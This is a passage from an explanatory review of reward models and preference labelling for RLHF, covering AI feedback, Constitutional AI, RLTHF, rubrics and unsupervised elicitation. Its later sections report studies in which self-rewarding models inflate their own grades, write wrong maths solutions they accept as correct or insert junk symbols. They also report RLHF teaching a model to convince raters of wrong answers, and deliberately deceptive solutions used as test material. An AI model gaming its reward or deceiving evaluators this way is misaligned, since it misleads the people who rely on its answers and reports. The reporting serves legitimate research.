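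Larger models also got steadily better at telling policies apart. In the fitted formula, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has about 9% less loss. The fit uses models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the loss doesn't measure how well the models predict human preferences. Generating more training data would also take a lot of compute, since every example needs new text from several models.

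Dou and colleagues, who developed POLAR, found that it beat WorldPM on all four policies they trained, even though the WorldPM model had ten times as many parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from 47.36 to 56.33 with POLAR and to 49.64 with WorldPM. They used a version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, so the two reward models also differed in their labels and in their access to reference answers. Independent tests of either model would be more convincing, but none seems to be available.

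### How much the base model already knows

All of these reward models start from a pretrained language model, and some start from one that has already learned from human preferences. GRAM's base was an "Instruct" version of Llama 3, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and put through RLHF. This may explain why a version of GRAM that Wang and colleagues trained only on unlabelled answers still performed comparably at choosing the better answer. The unlabelled answers contained no information about which was better, so that ability probably came from the base model.

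*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) offers further evidence that base models already hold much of what a reward model needs. The method keeps a model for images and text fixed and trains only a small scoring layer, with a few thousand parameters and no labels from human annotators. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) by 6.6 points on one benchmark of visual judgements and matched it on two others. A layer that small can do little more than read out distinctions the base model already makes. The training pairs still determine which distinctions it reads out, and the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose where in the model to attach the layer.

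A strong base model doesn't make the extra stage redundant, however. The tests of WorldPM, GRAM and POLAR that omitted the extra stage kept the base model the same, and the reward models did worse without it. WorldPM's results also suggest that a stronger base model makes the extra stage more useful. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons, average accuracy on the five objective tests was:

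| Base model | Without votes | With votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 64.4% | 65.2% | 0.8 points |
| 72 billion parameters | 65.5% | 70.8% | 5.3 points |

Using a larger model without the votes added only 1.1 points, and adding the votes to the smaller model gained even less. Most of the improvement appeared when the developers did both. On people's choices in Chatbot Arena, by contrast, adding the votes gained 1.6 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one.

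Pretraining on votes therefore helps most on questions with a right answer, where developers depend least on human labels. WorldPM's developers note that programs and reference answers now provide most of the reward for objective tasks, while reward models remain indispensable for subjective ones. For subjective tasks, they expect better annotation and better models of preference to help more than further pretraining.

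## Letting models label and sending people the hard cases

A language model that can write answers can also compare them, so a developer can use one as a judge to get preference labels without hiring annotators, a method called AI feedback. The judge is often much larger than the reward model, so it can recognise faults that the reward model has not learned to detect.

The most obvious advantage of model labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o can provide one for less than a cent. At those prices, Llama 2's 1.4 million labels would cost at least $1.4 million from people and under $14,000 from the model. Lambert adds that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while models get better and cheaper.

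Speed may matter even more. Vendors deliver human labels in weekly batches, but a judge can compare the current policy's outputs as soon as they exist, so its labels can stay up to date. The judge's instructions are also easy to change. If a developer decides that its policy refuses too many harmless requests, it can rewrite a paragraph of the instructions and have the judge relabel everything, without having to hire the annotators again.

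Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than machine labels. Hybrid methods therefore have a model label most of the data and try to send people the examples it is likely to get wrong.

### How a judge produces a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a typical procedure. The judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the user's request and two answers numbered 1 and 2. It stops where the verdict should come. The researchers then read off the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescale them:

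q = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.20, then q is 0.75. The reward model trains on this "soft" label with the loss

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where p is its own predicted probability that answer 1 wins. The loss is smallest when p equals q. As with GRAM's label smoothing, the scores therefore stop moving apart at a finite gap, which for a 75% label is 1.1 points.

Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. If answer A gets 75% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, its label is 60%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put the answers in random order instead. This takes no extra computation. Each label still contains the error, but the errors no longer favour the same side throughout the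 dataset.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing usually helps. On Reddit summaries, it raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. A developer can also sample several explanations and combine the verdicts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) got a small improvement from averaging over five explanations, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced agreement with people. Liu and colleagues combined votes within each of several models and then across them to limit the influence of any one model's bias.

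Explanations also make judges overconfident. Once a judge has written that answer 1 is better, it gives "1" a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than limiting them to between 20% and 80%. A 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 points between the two answers' scores, so no verdict could create a large gap. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

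Lee and colleagues' largest judge, with its best prompt, matched human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs. They compare this with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same dataset. The comparison favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotators had been confident, while the human figures include harder ones. The smallest judge matched human labels on 62.7% of pairs.

### Constitutional AI

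*Constitutional AI* introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of machine-made data in RLHF, and says Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

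In the first stage, the assistant answered requests designed to draw out harmful content. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times per request. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 requests of the same kind, and a judge chose between them according to a randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

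The method was a hybrid, because the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of all its labels. Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness, and didn't try to find the hard cases in either group.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. This doesn't show that the judge was more accurate, because the human labels and the evaluation used different standards. Anthropic had collected the labels earlier, from workers who simply chose the less harmful answer and so often rewarded evasive ones. For the final evaluation, it told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result does show how easily a developer can change the goal with AI feedback, since the new one took a few sentences to write.

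The policy could still over-optimise. After too much training, it became overly harsh towards some users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful requests. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

### Human and AI labels compared directly

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared the two kinds of label on the same pairs. They took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of conversations with Anthropic's early assistants, and had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 label the pairs again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to train a policy from the smallest PaLM 2. People then ranked the policies' outputs:

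| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from AI labels beats supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Policy from human labels beats supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| Policy from AI labels beats policy from human labels | 50% | 52% |

The two policies did equally well, within the margin of error. For harmlessness, people judged each answer separately and rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the supervised model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At Lambert's 2026 prices, they cost at most a hundredth as much.

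This is good evidence that a judge can replace ordinary crowdworkers on familiar tasks. But the researchers still used human labels to choose the judge's prompt for each task, testing candidates against 3,000 to 4,000 human choices. The human labels in the conversation data were also a weak standard of comparison, because crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Simply combining the human and AI labels did no better than using the human labels alone.

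Lee and colleagues also tested a direct version with no reward model. The judge rates each new output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the judge's probabilities. If it gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the output scores 7.5 before rescaling. This avoids relying on a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy changes. When the judge was a small model, people preferred this version's summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time. But the judge has to run on every output the policy generates, which takes much more compute when the judge is large.

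The researchers still recommend carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers, so developers in those fields have a strong reason to find out which of the judge's labels need checking.

### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find those labels. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, relies on the fact that a reward model learns common patterns more easily than exceptions. If most of the judge's labels are right, the wrong ones will often contradict the pattern and fit poorly. The procedure, which Xu and colleagues developed mainly at Microsoft, has six steps:

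1. A judge labels every pair, using a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. For each pair, the algorithm subtracts the score of the rejected output from the score of the preferred one, and sorts the pairs by this gap. Large positive gaps mean that the reward model agrees with the judge, and negative gaps mean that it disagrees.
4. The algorithm reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically. People start labelling where that group ends, among pairs that are still likely to be wrong.
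5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the judge's most reliable ones. The algorithm repeats each human label, normally four times, so that the judge's labels don't drown it out. It leaves out judge labels with small gaps.
6. The cycle returns to step 3. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset, and a policy trains on the result.

The sorted gaps form a curve with two sharp bends, which the algorithm uses to set the boundaries. For example, if the upper bend is at a gap of 3 points, the algorithm reverses labels with gaps below −3. Its standard for keeping judge labels is strict at first and loosens as the labels improve.

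Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on about 161,000 comparisons of conversations with Anthropic's early assistants and 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used about 9,700 human labels for the conversations (6% of the full dataset) and about 6,500 for the summaries (7%). The reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries.

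They then trained policies with DPO and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare their answers with those of a supervised model:

| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, cleaned | 55.7% | 60.2% |

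The "human" corrections described in the last row came from the labels supplied with the datasets, and nobody labelled anything new for this experiment. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of those labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated this cleaned set as the truth and revealed parts of it when RLTHF required human corrections.

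This makes the 6–7% figure hard to apply to a real project. Each correction benefited from a reward model trained on the entire human-labelled dataset, which a developer starting from unlabelled pairs wouldn't have. The cleaned labels are also easier for another reward model to learn, because they follow the patterns the first one learned. Xu and colleagues cleaned the labels because human errors get mixed up with the hard cases RLTHF selects. But a real annotator would make those errors too, and the algorithm would repeat each one four times.

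On the hardest pairs in the summary dataset, labellers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time. By the rule 2 × agreement − 1, a label on such a pair is worth roughly 0.30 of a clean one, so it would take about 23% of the full labelling effort to supply the same information as 7% with clean labels, which would still be a large saving.

The results support choosing pairs by how badly they fit, since the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. But human labels helped little without the rest of the method. In a test with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them or filtering the judge's labels gave 75.8%, and the full method gave 87.7%.

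Like selection by disagreement, RLTHF can't easily find a mistake that the judge makes consistently, because the reward model learns the mistake too. Before the cycle starts, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs with large positive gaps, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a judge that gets the task badly wrong, but it could miss a bias that affects only some kinds of prompt.

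### Routing in advance

RLTHF identifies hard cases after the judge has labelled everything. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) proposed training a router to assign each comparison to either a person or a language model. The router has to learn from examples with both human and machine labels, so it takes more work to set up. Once trained, it could divide a new batch immediately, whereas RLTHF needs several rounds of human labelling. That would suit developers who get their labels from a vendor each week. But the right division depends on the judge, so a router trained with one judge may send people the wrong cases after the developer switches to a better one.

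Lambert reports that later research on AI feedback favours this kind of division. On tests that include some reasoning as well as chat, the best results come from sending a set of challenging examples to people and most of the data to a model. He notes that no study has examined the balance between human and model labelling across a broad range of subjects.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI used people mainly to guide the model judges. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of which already had machine labels of uncertain quality, and built a smaller human-verified set to help sort them.

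They worked in eight rounds. In each, people verified some pairs, and a reward model trained on machine labels was tested against the human labels. The algorithm then found new pairs similar to each tested pair, taking eight if the reward model got that pair wrong and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if it got it right with confidence p. A correct answer with 60% confidence therefore added four new pairs, and one with 90% confidence added one. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

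The rest of the process involved no people. The algorithm decided which of the remaining public pairs to keep, using a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, the best reward model from the eight rounds, and the judges. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues put the number of human labels below 500,000 but don't give an exact figure. They report that fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At their estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the total cost was between $8,000 and $84,000, although some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

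This human work made a large difference. After eight rounds, the reward model averaged 83.0% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.5% when judges and a reward model were used without human guidance. The finished 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

The benefit of human labels also depended heavily on the tools annotators had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other language models to check facts and run code.

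The annotators also gave priority to questions with objective answers and little controversy, rather than to the most contested pairs, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming, where the annotators weren't always experts. RLTHF uses a reward model to pick out the most doubtful pairs and sends them to people, which works only if those people can tell which output is better.

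The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole collection. Better judges may need less guidance, so the same human work would probably add less than 8.5 points in 2026.

### Rubrics

In all these methods, people still judge one pair at a time. A rubric, like those that Mercor's experts write, lets the same human effort cover many outputs. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. A doctor might write:

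| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 |
| Explains why the risk rises | 2 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen anyway | −2 |

A judge model checks each criterion separately and adds up the points. An answer that gives the warning and the explanation scores 7 out of 10. One that meets the first three criteria but also recommends a dose scores 8, so the doctor might increase the penalty. Reinforcement learning can use the total as a reward, much as it uses the result when a program checks a mathematical answer.

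If the doctor earns $150 an hour and takes 40 minutes, the rubric costs $100. If the judge uses it to score 16 answers in each of 50 training rounds, that comes to 12.5 cents for each of the 800 scores, plus the cost of running the judge. The specialist in the earlier example charged $50 for a single comparison. A rubric also stays useful as the policy changes, at least until nearly every answer meets all the criteria.

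Sometimes a language model writes the rubric instead of an expert. Lambert describes a prompt that has a model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria from a science question and a reference answer. Developers usually need a separate rubric for every prompt, so they often start from a general one for the field and let a model fill in the details. This saves more human time, but the model then sets the standard for a good answer as well as grading answers against it.

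Lambert considers it established that training with rubrics meaningfully improves models in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Rubrics can also make a model a better judge. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the reward-model benchmark, Liu and colleagues list two rubric-based judges at 80.5% and 82.1%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Their own reward model scored 84.1% without rubrics, so a developer with enough well-checked comparisons may not need rubrics to predict preferences. Rubrics seem most useful where expert judgements are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

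### What developers disclose

NVIDIA is among the more open developers. According to Lambert, it trained several of its recent models, including Nemotron Nano 3, on a mix of human preference labels from Scale AI and feedback from language models.

Outsiders generally can't tell what share of the labels for the latest models came from people, or which prompts those people judged. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they still find it useful and explains why they say little about it. Yet published research often finds that machine labels do about as well. The laboratories may know of benefits that academic benchmarks miss, such as finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data provides that control. He advises trying AI feedback first and expecting to add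 human labels as a project grows.

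## Training without human preference labels

In AI feedback, a model does the labelling, but that model has usually learned from human preference labels itself. A more radical proposal uses no preference labels at any stage. Its supporters argue that a language model has already learned from human-written text what people mean by "helpful" or "true", so developers only need to get it to apply these concepts.

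Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, defend this view in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Wen earlier led the study in which RLHF made a model better at convincing raters of wrong answers. If people can't judge an output reliably, their labels may hold the model back. The researchers also cite evidence that pretrained models, given enough attempts at a problem, can match or beat versions with further training. Their main experiments start from models that have only been pretrained, unlike GRAM's.

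### Internal Coherence Maximization

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. Each example is a claim, such as "answer A is more helpful than answer B", and its label is True or False. The method gives a complete set of labels this score:

score = α · Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − contradictions

The algorithm calculates the first part of the score, mutual predictability, by putting all the other labelled examples in the prompt and measuring the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. It repeats this for each label and adds up the results. The sum is high if all the labels follow one concept the model has learned. Labelling every claim True can also make the labels easy to predict, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as rating A better than B and also B better than A. The weight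 α is normally 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- A: lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: cheating a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: writing correct code is more harmless than cheating the tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented, and each applies to all four labels in its row. A contradictory pair counts twice, once from each side.

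| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | 4 | −25.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | 0 | −240.8 |

Real datasets have far too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

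1. **Initial labelling.** The algorithm labels a few examples at random, usually eight. With none, the model has too little context to understand the task, and with too many, the search gets stuck on bad labels. In the toy set, suppose that A starts as True.
2. **Relabelling.** It picks another example, or one it has labelled before, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others. It favours unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones, so B probably comes next. Suppose the model calls B True.
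3. **Consistency repair.** A and B now contradict each other. The algorithm compares the two consistent options and takes the one with the higher score, which makes A False and B True. A bad starting label doesn't have to survive.
4. **Acceptance.** It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, so that the search can escape from a poor solution. A drop of 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and about 1% after 2,000 steps.

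The algorithm then moves on to C and D. On real data, it took two to four steps per example. In one test, starting from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. The ban on contradictions mattered more, at least for preferences, because without it the search almost always ended with the same label on every comparison.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues labelled 2,000 to 2,600 examples for each of three tasks, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on them, and measured accuracy on new examples. For comparison, they also trained models on the labels supplied with each dataset and on labels from GPT-4o.

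| Task | Supplied labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

Only the last task concerns preferences. Each training label supplied with it was one crowdworker's judgement, and each test label was a majority vote among four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead therefore means it predicted the majority vote better than a model trained on noisy individual judgements. Careful labels like those NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer2 would have been harder to beat.

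The most ambitious experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet and better human labels, which the researchers call "production-grade". They took 5,000 pairs of outputs and gave the pretrained model one sentence of guidance: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B." The outputs were too long to all fit in one prompt, so they used a variant of ICM that divides the pairs into groups, fine-tunes the model on all groups but one, and relabels the remaining group. This resembles self-training, except that the starting labels come from the pretrained model.

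The resulting reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench. A model trained on human labels for the same 5,000 pairs did better on average, largely because it scored 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. But ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%. This matters for a developer who can afford only a few hundred expert judgements, since unlabelled pairs cost very little.

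The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming, perhaps because the human labels were particularly good in those two areas. It also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat.

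A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, and no people compared the assistants. If Anthropic trained that reward model on human preferences, as seems likely, the experiment removed human labels from training but still relied on them to define success. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, claimed that for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant trained without supervision outperformed the human-supervised one. They claim only a tie for the larger model.

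### Simpler methods and a failed reproduction

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. Their most effective simple method asks the model for labels, removes contradictions, puts some of the labelled examples in the next prompt, and repeats. Fine-tuning on these labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels, without ICM's elaborate search. Fabien Roger worked on both this paper and the original ICM paper.

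The task was easier still on Alpaca, where a single example with a random label in the prompt brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The example seems to have shown the model what kind of answer to give, and its label hardly mattered. This supports the idea that the model could already do much of what the task required. Matching human labels on Alpaca is also a much less impressive result, because those labels added little.

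The advantage of real labels appeared with more data. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by around 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of labels teaches the model something new, while a small one mainly brings out what it had already learned. They didn't run ICM itself at the larger size.

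They also couldn't reproduce ICM's results. With the published code and settings that the original team confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would help, but a developer can't identify the peak without correct labels.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate flaw, because the correct labels leak into a method that is supposed to work without them. ICM's consistency rule for that dataset requires two answers to a question to get the same label whenever their correct labels match. For instance, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that isn't a capital. The rule makes the model label all three the same way, so identifying one as wrong is enough to reject them all.

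The original algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because checking each new label means running the model on every example labelled so far. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that labelling n examples takes at least n/2 runs per example, which comes to about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 12.5 million for 5,000. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end processors, while their simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

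### Coherence as a regulariser

These results still need an explanation, since labels that a model produces for itself contain no new information from people. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer one. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the answers to different questions and P is the pretrained model's probability. Each answer is conditional only on the earlier ones, whereas ICM conditions each label on all the others, so the two scores are close relatives but not identical.

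In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Answering questions jointly can therefore reveal a pattern that the model misses when it answers them one at a time.

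Without the minus sign, coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's probabilities. Favouring short descriptions is a form of regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that stops a model from fitting quirks in its training data. If a set of answers takes b bits to describe, and N randomly chosen questions have known answers, the gap between its accuracy on those questions and on all questions is at most

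√((2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is about 10 percentage points for a description of 100 bits and 32 points for one of 1,000 bits.

The formula requires known answers, which ICM does not have. Qiu and colleagues reply that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. The pretraining text is unlabelled, but people wrote it, and it contains their answers to a vast number of questions. On this view, the whole pipeline is semi-supervised, even though the search for coherence uses no labels.

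They prove that the best model to use for this penalty is the one closest to the process that produced the data, in the sense that it maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. This is a reason to use a well-pretrained model, but it isn't evidence that coherence works better than other kinds of regularisation. They acknowledge that they haven't tested that. It also remains a conjecture that maximising coherence alone gives the same result as combining it with known answers.

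In their small experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths questions, using its other answers as context. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on separate questions. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers. In early runs the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, so the researchers mixed in answers based on the original prompt at every step. This is similar to a KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point.

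### Coherent mistakes and missing preferences

A set of labels can be consistent but wrong. The third row of the toy table, where lying and cheating count as harmless, contains no contradictions. It scores lower only because the model assigns honesty a higher probability. A model that had learned the opposite would pick the opposite labels, and the score would not reveal the error. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) raises a similar objection to self-training in general. It argues that self-training needs a signal from outside the model, since even a second model acting as a checker can come to reward the same flaws.

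Qiu and colleagues answer that pretraining rules out most coherent falsehoods. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it conflicts with much of what the model has read. They note that people came to reject slavery partly because it contradicted the idea of universal human rights. But they say such ideologies fail when they meet new observations, and a model searching through its own labels gets none, so the example also shows the limits of their answer.

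Comparing answers can expose some errors. In another of their experiments, a very small model scored GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems, some of which GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. The small model assigned the deceptive solutions a higher probability than the honest ones when it scored each solution alone. When it measured how well solutions to related problems predicted each other, the honest ones scored higher. However, the deception was artificial and may have been easier to detect than a mistake that a model treats as correct.

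Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on data where something other than the truth stands out. They tested the repeated-labelling method, as a substitute for ICM that needs less computation, and several methods that read a model's internal activity. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, cut the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The repeated-labelling method made this error too, although it avoided a similar one on a set of news comments.

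The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. This is especially concerning for preferences, because many questions have no single right answer and a developer would want the model to be unsure. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods mainly where they have no reliable labels to check against.

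ICM can't find preferences that the model doesn't already have. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because consistency among the labels couldn't reveal such an arbitrary preference.

A developer with that taste could add it to the instructions, and Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to apply written principles like those in Constitutional AI. They still want people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. But if users dislike an assistant's tone and can't explain why, their choices may be the only evidence of what they want. ICM is therefore better suited to widely shared standards that the pretraining text covers at length than to a product's particular style or a minority's tastes.

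### Models that reward themselves

ICM fixes its labels before reinforcement learning begins, whereas in an earlier approach the model keeps judging its own work as it learns. Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that human performance limits a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. They had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, score them, and train on the resulting preferences with DPO. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and at judging answers. It then outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares the answers.

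Later researchers also had the model judge its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that these methods still did poorly on mathematics and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers.

Three rounds are too few to show what happens when such training continues. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first, the model did about as well as one trained on correct answers, but it then learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, the same self-reinforcing error that affects pseudo-labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, even with careful tuning.

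The form of collapse depends on the reward. One of the five rewards is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learns to write very short answers. Rewards based on average certainty per token don't have this bias, but they encourage repetition, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times.

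If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it can raise that reward without changing its answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves that always giving full marks then yields a higher reward than grading honestly, unless every answer is perfect, and reports inflated grades in its experiments. Similar problems occur in creative writing, which is closer to the tasks for which developers need preference labels. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model that trained directly on its own checks of its stories began to insert strings of stray symbols into them.

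In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write incorrect maths solutions that it would itself accept as correct, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. Training stayed stable when the evaluator could see the right answer for just 1% of the prompts. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people would have to supply reference answers or judgements for that 1%. If 1% were also enough for InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, people would need to do this for about 310 of them.

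## What more labels buy, and what the same money buys

Saving human labels matters only if a shortage of them limits RLHF. Several teams have scaled up their data and found that the policy soon stopped improving. This seems to suggest that labels aren't the limit only where the added data was preference labels, and some of the teams added training prompts instead.

A training prompt is a request that the policy answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model scores the answer, so adding a prompt takes almost no human time. A million extra labels might still help even if adding as many prompts did not.

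### How reward models improve with more labels

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels in their experiments on over-optimisation, which used a large reward model in place of human judges. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models they trained did little better than chance. Above that number, all the models improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster. More labels also led to higher true scores after optimisation, and to less over-optimisation.

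The researchers also tested whether the reward models just needed longer training. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to the true score, while using four times as many labels raised it substantially, so the benefit came from the new judgements.

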